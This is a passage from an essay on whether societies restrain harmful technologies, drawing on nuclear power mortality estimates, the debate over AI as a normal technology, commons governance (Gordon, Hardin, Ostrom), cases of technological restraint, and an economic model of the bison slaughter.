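The harm done by waiting is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people a missing technology would have saved. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated it indirectly, by asking how many more people would have died between 1971 and 2009 if fossil fuels had generated the electricity that nuclear plants produced.

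They assumed that coal plants would have replaced reactors that ran at more than 65% of their capacity and gas plants would have replaced the rest, which made the replacement about 95% coal. They then applied death rates from accidents and air pollution, drawn mainly from European data. These rates were about 28.7 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. They estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900.

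The true number could be much higher or lower, because the death rate for coal is uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. The calculation also leaves out the risk that nuclear power helps more countries build weapons, which Kharecha and Hansen thought too uncertain to quantify. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues accused them of picking the worst estimates for coal and of treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. In their *Response to comment* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied both charges and pointed out that they had given averages with full ranges.

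The estimate of 1.84 million lives saved covers plants that companies and governments built, so it doesn't measure the deaths caused by delaying a new one. Those depend on what supplies the electricity in the meantime. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At the same death rates, using coal instead would cause about 225 extra deaths a year, or 2,250 over a ten-year delay. With gas the figure would be about 22 a year, and with wind or hydropower it would be close to zero.

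The example also counts against the belief that harms get corrected. Nearly all of these deaths would have come from coal, an older technology that people kept using long after they knew its smoke was harmful. Kharecha and Hansen cite an estimate that outdoor air pollution, largely from fossil fuels, was still killing more than a million people a year in the decade before they wrote.

### AI as a normal technology

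Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect people to have time to learn from their mistakes with AI. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and people deciding to use those products. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

In a World Bank presentation based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan explained why adopting AI takes time. A model that can do a task in a test may not do it reliably enough to sell. A company that buys the product must still reorganize its work, and sometimes laws and professional customs must change too. Similarly, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt factories around small motors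 on each machine. Narayanan cited an early estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

If AI spreads this slowly, people can discover its faults while relatively few depend on it. But this only helps if somebody uses the time to find and fix those faults. Cars also took decades to spread and still became entrenched.

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from deliberate misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system, but a criminal can use one to attack the hospital today. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's economic effects so far looked normal but thought its dangers might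 justify extraordinary government action, such as restricting what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience to deal with misuse, as Wildavsky did. Their main example is computer security. When self-spreading programs called worms began to cause billions of dollars of damage, software companies improved their products and paid people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Attackers could freely obtain tools that find flaws automatically, but defenders used them too and had better access to the systems they were testing. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan want closer screening of synthetic DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, since an attacker needs materials as well as instructions.

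They think powerful AI would be much harder to keep out of the wrong hands than nuclear weapons have been. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. To preserve even that gap, governments would need more and more control over what people may build and publish. They note that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software, which now protects online banking.

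People could recover from computer worms by reinstalling their software. An engineered disease would be harder to recover from, and better screening in one country would not stop someone from ordering materials in another. Resilience also requires governments to do a lot of work in advance. Narayanan said of catastrophic risks in his presentation that "we have work to do but we're on track." By May 2026, he and Kapoor were calling the official record on resilience underwhelming and blaming the federal government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking. Their alternative to emergency powers therefore depends on institutions they think are performing badly.

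The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the comparison with electricity. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years of the essay's publication and become so capable that today's limits no longer apply. Electricity could not improve itself, so if the forecast is right, the history of electric motors in factories is a poor guide to AI.

### People who lived through the change

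David Manheim (2026) accepts that AI may be a normal technology and finds this alarming. His post on the forum LessWrong, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, argues that the two largest technological changes in history, farming and industry, harmed most of the people who lived through them. He does not dispute that both were good for humanity in the end, but he estimates that the bad period lasted about 10,000 years for farming and about 100 for industry.

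Archaeologists have found support for the claim about farming. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, researchers compared skeletons from before and after people took up farming in many parts of the world. In most places they found more signs of infection and poor nutrition among farmers. But James Wood and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that disease takes time to mark a skeleton, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to survive an illness that killed others quickly. Farmers' health probably got worse in many places, but the skeletons don't establish "ten thousand years of greatly worsened health and lifespans."

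The evidence on British cities is better. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, then recovered slowly. In England and Wales as a whole it was about 40. So Manheim is right about the cities, though the worst years came a little before the mid-century rise in deaths that he describes. He overstates factory employment when he says that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. That share fits all workers in manufacturing and crafts, many of whom worked at home or in small workshops.

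Some of the damage was also older than the factories. A commenter on Manheim's post notes that big cities had needed a steady supply of newcomers to replace their dead since Roman times, and that child labour was normal long before industry. Manheim replies that pollution did enormous harm in the places that industrialized first. He agrees that regulation eventually stopped the worst abuses, and also credits John Snow's discovery of the source of a cholera outbreak in 1854, London's new sewers and the Public Health Act of 1875. People corrected these harms, but it took decades.

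To look beyond his two examples, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations. It added writing, iron, and the combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had initially harmed most of the people affected, and it supplied one for each. Manheim admits that this was a leading question, which he wrote after a more neutral version produced an answer without the harms. The list therefore shows only that someone can make a case against each technology.

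He also makes exceptions for vaccines, sanitation and infection control, which helped people almost at once, and he thinks refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles probably did too. His explanation is that technologies that directly meet a need tend to be good from the start, while those that change how people produce things or organize themselves tend to strengthen the powerful first, often at other people's expense. AI could do both, for example by helping doctors find tumours and helping employers monitor staff.

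Manheim warns against taking comfort from AI's benefits so far. Farming at first brought more food, and industry brought jobs and cheap goods, and the worst effects of both came later. The warning is fair, but it does not show that AI's harms will follow the same pattern, since vaccines also helped people at first and no comparable harm came later.

He acknowledges that the sample is so small, and the cases differ so much, that people's views about what has changed could easily outweigh the historical average. He is also unsure whether AI should be compared to past technologies at all, or to the appearance of a new and cleverer species. Even if AI has surpassed humans by 2040 and enthusiasts agree the result is at least moderately good, he gives two-to-one odds that people will widely agree there was a period when AI was clearly doing more harm than good.

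### Whose welfare, and which mistakes

Manheim and the optimists agree on much of the history but disagree about how to weigh the harms against the benefits. A child who died in Manchester in 1835 gained nothing from the Public Health Act of 1875. To call industrialization a success, one has to weigh that child's loss against the gains of people born later. Manheim notes that such comparisons usually give future people the same weight as those alive now, and that some people reject this approach. Farming raises a harder problem because it fed a much larger population. Some would say that the additional lives made up for worse health, while others would say that nobody benefits merely by being born.

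Even people who give everyone equal weight can reach opposite conclusions about a technology if they judge it over different periods. Industrialization looks very beneficial over two centuries, but a factory worker in 1835 who judged it by the previous ten years might reasonably have wanted it stopped. Voters have to judge AI on a similarly short record.

Whatever period is used to judge technology, later gains can't make up for a mistake that nobody survives. Wildavsky's method depends on keeping trials small, so that people survive the failures and learn from them, and Short objected in 1990 that damage to the biosphere might become irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome for AI, so someone could accept their forecast and still fear a 5% chance of catastrophe. Even a small risk adds up if people take it repeatedly. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that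 relying on prevention is also dangerous. They argue that if a single breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, restrictions on the leading companies would fail all at once, and a society that had relied on those restrictions would suffer more damage.

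## The view that institutions decide, and the technologies people held back

Another answer to the distrust argument is that the same people can be reckless under one set of rules and careful under another. On this view, the outcome depends on who may use a technology, who bears the damage, and whether the users can agree on a limit and enforce it. Someone can hold this view without thinking that people are good or that technology has mostly helped. If this view is right, past disasters are evidence about the rules people lived under, and better rules could have prevented many of them. The theory behind this view comes from research on fisheries and pastures.

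### Why fishermen overfish

In the summer of 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. Lobster catches had not grown for years despite many more traps and fishermen, and the fishermen earned little. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2023) describes how he turned this observation into a theory over the next three years. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) traced the problem to open access to fish that nobody owned.

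His model of a fishery has four equations:

- P = a − bL. The more fish the boats catch (L), the smaller the fish population (P).
- L = cEP. The catch depends on the fishing effort (E) and on how many fish there are.
- C = qE. Each unit of effort costs q.
- R = L − C. The fishermen's profit (R) is the value of the catch minus the cost.

The other letters are fixed numbers. For example, a is the population when nobody fishes, and c measures how good the boats are at catching fish.

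A made-up fishery shows what follows. Suppose that running a boat for a season costs as much as one tonne of fish is worth.

| Boats | Total catch (tonnes) | Catch per boat | Profit per boat | Fish left, compared with no fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 267 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 300 | 300 | 1.0 | 0 | 25% |

The fishermen as a group earn most with 100 boats. But the owner of a 101st boat can expect to catch almost two tonnes at a cost equal to the value of one, so he joins. His boat adds about one tonne to the total catch, and the rest of what he catches would otherwise have gone to the other boats. Owners keep joining until there are 300 boats and nobody makes a profit. This can happen even if no owner is ignorant or unusually greedy, since an owner who keeps his boat in port only leaves more fish for the others.

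In the model, better technology can also make open access worse. Boats stop joining when the value of the catch equals its cost, so cEP = qE and P = q/c. If new nets catch twice as many fish for the same effort, c doubles and the surviving population halves, from 25% to 12.5%. Loss of profit is a forced limit, but it depends on the cost of fishing, not on how many fish the species needs to recover. When animals are still cheap to kill after most of them are gone, the limit can come too late, as it did for the bison, which anyone could hunt.

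The biologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that he credited William Forster Lloyd, a lecturer of the 1830s, but did not mention Gordon. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds a cow keeps the whole gain while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Without rules to prevent this, he wrote, people in a commons are "free only to bring on universal ruin." His remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon," meaning rules like the laws against robbing banks.

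Gordon and Hardin are often cited together, but Karpoff (2021) objects that Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited resources, while Gordon and other economists had already traced the problem to a lack of property rights. The difference affects the distrust argument, because people need a stronger power over them if freedom is the problem, but a change in ownership might be enough if the problem is that nobody owns the fish. In fisheries, Gordon's argument led governments to give boat owners tradable individual quotas.

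### Villagers who set their own limits

Hardin assumed that the herdsmen could not change the rules of their pasture. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, studied people who changed theirs. One example is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, where the anthropologist Robert Netting had done fieldwork. Families there own their fields and gardens privately but share the summer pasture and forests. In February 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate the shared land. Outsiders who bought land in the village got no right to the pasture unless existing members admitted them.

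Since 1517 the village has forbidden anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Netting found people still enforcing this rule in the 1970s. The rule is easy to check because someone has to count each family's cows when they arrive on the mountain anyway, to work out how much cheese the family will get. A local official fines anyone who sends too many and keeps half the money.

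The villagers knew how to divide land into private plots, since they had done it with their fields. Netting thought they kept the pasture in common because its yield was low and unreliable and cattle needed a large area. All citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to discuss the rules and elect officials. The land has stayed productive for centuries.

Ostrom compared Törbel with other shared forests, pastures and irrigation systems in Japan, Spain and the Philippines, the oldest of which had lasted more than 1,000 years. Their detailed rules had little in common, but she identified eight "design principles" that the lasting systems shared and the failed ones mostly lacked. In a slightly updated form, they are:

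1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more.
3. Most of the users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who watch over the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.
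8. If the resource is part of a larger system, local groups belong to larger ones that govern the whole.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested these principles, and two-thirds of the studies supported them.

People in the lasting systems often had good reason to cheat. In a drought, a Spanish farmer who stole water might save a whole season's crop, and the fines were usually a small fraction of what cheating could earn. Ostrom found that people mostly kept the rules anyway. This supports the coordination reading because it suggests that many people will accept a limit when they can see their neighbours accepting it.

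The economists Roy Gardner and James Walker worked with Ostrom to test this in a laboratory. They gave each of eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared one, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. The group would earn the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared investment. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64. In the experiment, players who could not talk to each other put in even more. When the experimenters let them talk, the players put in less and earned more, although nobody could enforce a promise.

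The experiment is strong evidence that changing the rules can change behaviour, but it involved small groups and small sums. The field cases can't show how often people succeed, because Ostrom picked them for having lasted. Most also involve neighbours who can watch one another. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research that supports Ostrom's principles, notes that people have to know each other to define who belongs to the group. Even in the Alps, some of the rare cases of overgrazing occurred where several villages shared one pasture without common rules. Besides its cow rule, Törbel relied on late marriage, celibacy and emigration, which kept its population down until the nineteenth century.

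### Whether overuse is inevitable

In *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993), the scientists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters drew a much darker conclusion from history, that resources are "inevitably overexploited, often to the point of collapse or extinction." Part of their explanation is political, since people who grow rich from a resource gain the power to prevent limits on its use. The rest concerns the limits of scientific knowledge. Scientists have no second ocean to experiment on, nature is too complicated for them to calculate a safe catch in advance, and fish populations vary so much from year to year that damage may go unnoticed until it is severe.

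They also describe a ratchet. In good years, fishing companies buy more boats. In bad years, they ask the government for help, and it subsidizes them because many jobs are at stake. The fleet stays too large because nothing discourages investment in good years and there is strong pressure not to scrap boats in bad ones.

The Californian sardine fishery shows how hard it is to act on a warning. Early in the fishery's history, state scientists recommended an annual quota, but the industry opposed it and found other scientists who would say that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. After the sardine collapsed, the Peruvian anchoveta became the next source of fish meal, and its catch fell from 10 million tonnes to almost nothing in a few years. Ludwig and colleagues add that scientists still disagreed about how much of that collapse was due to El Niño, a periodic warming of the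 Pacific.

Even agreement among scientists might not have helped. About 3,000 years ago, farmers in Sumer had to replace wheat with barley because irrigation had made their soil salty. In 1899 the soil scientist E. W. Hilgard warned that irrigation would have similar effects in California, but nobody listened. Cases like this count against the foresight reading.

Ludwig and colleagues go further and suggest that nobody can exploit a resource sustainably without overexploiting it first, because fishery managers can't tell where the limit is until they have gone past it and cut back. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, and it matters less when fish stocks can recover than when the damage is irreversible.

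But "inevitably" is too strong, even on their own evidence. They acknowledge that Pacific salmon did better after managers let more fish spawn and reduced catches on the high seas. Alaska then had record catches, although favourable ocean conditions probably helped. The ratchet also depends on subsidies, which governments can change.

The main disagreement with Ostrom is over who makes the rules. In Törbel, the families who set the grazing limit would have suffered from overgrazing, and they had no other valley to move to. A company that can move on to another fishery has less reason to save the first one, and more to gain from lobbying against a quota. Institutions may well decide the outcome, but people who benefit from overuse can sometimes set the institutions' rules.

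Ray Hilborn, one of the three, has since become much more optimistic. He told the Columbia Basin Bulletin that the common story of declining fish and failing management was "totally wrong." Hilborn and colleagues' *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020) covers the fish stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half the reported world catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached managers' target levels. In regions with less developed management, according to a summary by the food research platform TABLE, fleets took fish at three times the rate and fish were half as abundant.

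Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, reply that this result depends on how one averages very different stocks. For example, if one stock is at three times its target and two others have vanished, the average is exactly on target. The comparison between regions doesn't prove that management made the difference, since places that can afford to assess their fish may differ in other ways. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the claim that people overuse resources whatever the rules. Some of the healthy stocks had to recover from earlier overfishing, so Ludwig and colleagues were partly right about how late people act.

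### Three technologies that people held back

Disputes over a fishery usually start after people have begun fishing. It may be harder to give up a new technology before it has spread, especially for someone who expects to gain from it. The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because it would have harmed others.

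Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. The form of geoengineering he studied would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. The estimates in the table come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

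| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Large countries and global organizations | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Some countries | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
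| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in all | Drug companies and ethics boards | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get little credit for speed |

The figures are very rough. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that avoiding nuclear power costs tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, which is above the range in the table. The benefit of approving vaccines earlier also depends on how quickly factories could have made the doses.

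It is also unclear how tempted anyone was. A power company that builds a reactor instead of a coal plant isn't paid for the lives that cleaner air saves. Pfizer might have sold about as many doses if its vaccine had arrived two months earlier. A trillion-dollar benefit to the world may have been worth only a few billion to the people who could have pursued it. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

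He thinks social norms explain much of this restraint, especially when regulators enforced them. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might have lost its standing among doctors, and possibly its business. Small groups of scientists can also greatly influence a technology early on. Few scientists published on geoengineering until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen wrote a paper on using particles to reduce warming. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

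Holding a technology back may keep it unattractive. Until about 1970, American reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then public opposition and safety rules raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that could test its safety. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test their equipment, without releasing any particles. They postponed the flight after the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups protested, and never carried it out.

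### Scientists who stopped to check

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves began in 1971. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, researchers had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

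In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues did. About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. These included sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when the diseases people had feared did not appear.

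Scientists chose the pause at Asilomar in advance, so it is a counterexample to the claim that people stop only when a limit is forced on them. But it was an easy case. The pause lasted about seven months, nobody yet had a product to sell, and the scientists expected to go back to work. They also had reason to fear that politicians would impose stricter rules if they did nothing. The organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly starting to use genetic engineering to develop them, even as it joined the treaty that banned them.

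The physicists who designed the first nuclear bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it.

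Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in full in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They concluded that no temperature was likely to start a self-sustaining reaction, but still recommended more work. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later recalled that the scientists would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed this account.

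Nobody held back in this case, but it does show that people sometimes investigate a catastrophic risk before they take it, even in wartime. However, a few scientists judged the risk in secret on behalf of everyone alive, and nobody knows whether the army would have accepted a less reassuring answer. Their calculation could also have been wrong, as the one for Castle Bravo was.

### Technologies that nobody remembers

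Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, thinks that restraint is more common than it seems. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more research. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions that states considered or started 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive "death dust." Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

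Maas argues that people overlook such cases because a technology that nobody deployed leaves few traces. Suppose that states have considered 100 dangerous weapons, built 60 and given up 40. If historians remember 55 of the weapons that were built but only 5 of those given up, states will seem to have held back in about 8% of cases, when the true figure is 40%. People may also misread the cases they do remember, by assuming that a state gave up a weapon only because the weapon would never have worked.

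This is a good reason to distrust any count based on famous disasters. But a list of abandoned technologies has the opposite bias, since it leaves out the ones people went ahead with. It also includes many cases that have little to do with caution. English inventors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. For about 5,000 years, nobody seems to have thought of the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving. France abandoned hovertrains because of conflicts of interest within its elite. Verfassungsblog attributes only "a few cases" to real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

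The 160 cases therefore can't show how often people hold back when they have a strong reason to proceed. They do show that promising technologies are not inevitable, and that people at the time often expected them to go ahead.

### What made restraint possible

Weak incentives explain some of the successes. Biologists gave up very little in 1974, and restraint on geoengineering has not yet been seriously tested, because the worst harm from climate change is still to come. Nuclear weapons are better evidence, since governments believed that their countries' survival might depend on them. Sweden was close to being able to build a bomb by the late 1950s, but it had formally abandoned the idea by 1968. Its leaders had decided that a small arsenal would deter little, might draw the country into a war and would take money from the welfare state. Swedish voters had also turned against the bomb,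 so the incentive to build one, though once strong, had weakened by the time Sweden gave it up.

Restraint also depends on how many parties have to agree. Italy could reject nuclear power in its 1987 referendum without asking France to do the same. Geoengineering is much harder to prevent, because it might cost only $1–10 billion a year, which one large country could pay. Any lasting restraint would need the consent of every country that could afford geoengineering. Maas thinks restraint by a single state or company was easier when one institution controlled the technology, the public disliked it and there was nothing profitable to sell while it was being developed. He considers these conditions weak or absent for AI.

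An agreement among rivals also depends on whether they can catch cheats. The villagers of Törbel could easily see cows on a mountain pasture. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station, and a country that sprayed particles into the sky for years would be easy to notice. But a laboratory that develops biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Korzekwa cites the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

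Partial success is enough for some technologies but not for others. If two nuclear power stations produce twice as much waste as one, preventing half the stations from being built prevents half the harm. But if one laboratory could cause a global catastrophe, stopping nine out of ten laboratories might not be enough. Korzekwa raises the same worry about AI.

Some restraint may also have been a mistake. Countries that gave up nuclear power while still burning coal probably lost lives as a result, and Korzekwa thinks public support for current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken." The Chernobyl disaster justified designing reactors more carefully, but much of the public concluded that they should be abolished. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, but those men had not volunteered for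 anything like a vaccine trial.

Officials have an incentive to be too cautious, because they are more likely to be blamed for approving something harmful than for refusing something useful. If Korzekwa is right, people can hold back valuable technologies when somebody has the authority to refuse them. That counts against the claim that only a forced limit can stop people, but it gives little assurance that they will hold back the right technologies.

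## What destroyed the American bison

Almost nobody on the Great Plains limited their hunting of bison. North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century, and 10 to 15 million were left around 1865. By the late 1880s fewer than 100 lived wild in the Plains states. The economist M. Scott Taylor gives these figures in *Buffalo Hunt* (2011). The figures are rough because nobody counted the herds. Historians estimate how many bison each square mile of grassland could feed and multiply that by the size of the range, almost three million square miles.

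Any explanation of the bison's destruction has to account for why the killing suddenly sped up soon after 1870, which is harder to explain than the killing itself. Settlers took more than a century to clear the bison from the land east of the Mississippi, mainly by farming their grazing land and hunting them for food. Hunters killed most of the rest in little more than ten years, on plains where farms covered less than 1% of the land in 1860.

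### Rifles, railroads and leather

Macmillan's US history textbook *The American Promise* gives the familiar account, in which factory owners wanted heavy leather belts for their machines, hunters had larger and more accurate rifles, and railroads cut the bison's range in two. In a review of the book *The Destruction of the Bison*, the historian Elliott West describes the popular version, in which white hunters shot bison with powerful rifles, sent the hides to market by rail and left most of the meat to rot.

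Hunters killed the bison, but the rifles and the railroads came before the slaughter. Accurate large-bore rifles went on sale in the last years of the Civil War, according to the History News Network. The Union Pacific railroad reached Cheyenne in 1867, and the Kansas Pacific reached Denver in August 1870. Yet William Hornaday, the Smithsonian's chief taxidermist, who wrote the classic history of the slaughter in 1889, thought that hunters of every kind had killed fewer than 500,000 bison a year before 1870, a number he believed the herds could replace.

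Hunters could sell very little of a bison in the 1860s. The meat was hard to get to a city before it spoiled, because trains had no refrigerated cars. Thick winter coats sold well as robes, but a hide from the southern herd, or from any bison killed outside the three winter months, was nearly worthless. Plains peoples had long tanned hides using the animal's brain, liver and fat, but this was slow.

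In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to make bison hides into leather. Bison leather was tougher and thicker than many kinds of cattle leather, which made it good for machine belts and probably for the soles of army boots. George "Hodoo" Brown, who hunted bison for meat, recalled complaining in May 1871 that the weather was too warm to get the meat to market. Other hunters told him to take the hides instead and gave him the name of a dealer in Leavenworth, Kansas, who would send him a cheque for them. Another hunter, J. Wright Mooar, remembered that an English firm had asked for 500 hides as an experiment and promised to take an unlimited number if it worked.

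### Why the hunters kept going

Taylor argues that the slaughter required the new tanning method, open access to the herds, and a price for hides that barely moved however many the hunters sold. He claims that together these three conditions are enough to explain it.

The tanning method made a bison worth killing anywhere and in any season, and open access gave hunters no reason to spare it. A glut would normally have lowered the price of hides until many hunters gave up, but the price stayed fairly steady because bison hides competed with heavy cattle hides and were a tiny part of a huge trade. Taylor estimates that about a million were exported in 1875, the peak year, which was only 3 or 4% of the world's hide exports. By his estimate, hunters received about $2.80 a hide in 1871 and still received $2.30 in 1885, when almost no bison were left, so nobody could have told from the price that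 the animals were running out.

Hunting also paid far better than other jobs open to young men without a trade. A typical crew had one man to shoot, two to skin, and a fourth to cook and keep watch. If they killed 60 bison a day for 25 days and sold the hides at $3 each, they made $4,500 in a month, before paying for ammunition and equipment. As cattle hands, the four of them would have earned about $200.

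Taylor's model describes how many people hunt and for how long. A hunter kills αS bison, where α is the hunter's skill and S is the size of the herd, because bison are easier to find when there are more of them. If each animal is worth p, the hunter earns pαS. Someone who could earn a wage w in another job will hunt if pαS exceeds w. When p jumped in 1871, hunting began to pay even for poor shots, and thousands may have joined in. As the herd shrank, the poor shots gave up first. The best hunters stayed until the herd had fallen to w/(pα), where α is their own skill.

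A made-up example shows how much the price matters. Suppose the best hunter can kill one in every 10,000 bison each month and could earn $50 a month elsewhere. If a dead bison is worth 50 cents, he stops when the herd falls to a million. If it is worth $3, he keeps hunting until only about 167,000 are left. As in Gordon's fishery, the species can die out if hunting still pays when the herd is too small to breed successfully.

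The model also includes births. Each year the herd changes by its natural growth, G(S), minus the kill. A common formula for natural growth is the logistic one:

G(S) = rS(1 − S/C)

Here C is the largest herd the land can feed, and r is the growth rate of a small herd with plenty of grass. A herd of size C doesn't grow, because deaths cancel births. A tiny herd adds few animals because it has few cows. A herd adds the most animals when its size is half of C.

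Taylor calculates the sustainable harvest on the Plains from a carrying capacity of 15 million bison and a growth rate of 0.2. The herd would grow fastest at 7.5 million, adding 0.2 × 7.5 million × ½, or 750,000 animals a year. Hunters could have killed that many every year indefinitely, but no more. Buffalo Bill Cody, who shot bison to feed railroad workers, claimed to have killed 4,000 to 5,000 a year, so at least 150 hunters like him would have been needed to reach the limit.

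If hunters instead kill 1.5 million a year from a herd of 12 million, the last animal dies in the fourteenth year. All figures in the table are in millions.

| Year | Herd at start of year | Natural growth | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 13 | 1.7 | 0.31 | 1.19 |
| 14 | 0.6 | 0.11 | All that remain |

For the first six years the yearly loss gets smaller, which an observer might mistake for a recovery. After that the loss grows every year, because fewer cows are left to have calves. If hunters killed 700,000 a year, the same herd would settle at about 9.4 million and the hunt could go on indefinitely. This example is simplified, since the real kill rose quickly and then fell as hunters ran out of animals.

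### What the trade figures show

Nobody recorded how many bison the hunters killed. In the mid-1870s Colonel Richard Dodge asked the three main railroads in bison country how many hides they had carried. Only the Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe replied, with a total of about 460,000 for 1872 to 1874. Dodge assumed that the other two had each carried as many. Because hunters lost many of the animals they shot and ruined many hides, he guessed that each hide shipped in 1872 represented three dead bison, and that this ratio had fallen to one and a quarter by 1874. His total came to just over three million.

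Taylor looked for the missing hides in American customs records of exports, which did not separate bison hides from cattle hides. He estimated cattle hide exports from the size of the national cattle herd and subtracted them from the total. He assumed that every hide exported in 1870, before the bison trade began, and in 1886, after it ended, came from cattle. This leaves almost six million bison hides, about five million of them from the southern herd. Allowing for waste, Taylor estimates that hunters killed almost nine million bison for export.

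Taylor checked the estimate against the known history. It falls almost to zero in 1880, just when hunters had finished off the southern herd and had not yet moved north in large numbers. His method set the estimate to zero in 1870 and 1886, but not in 1880, so the match is some evidence that the estimate is right.

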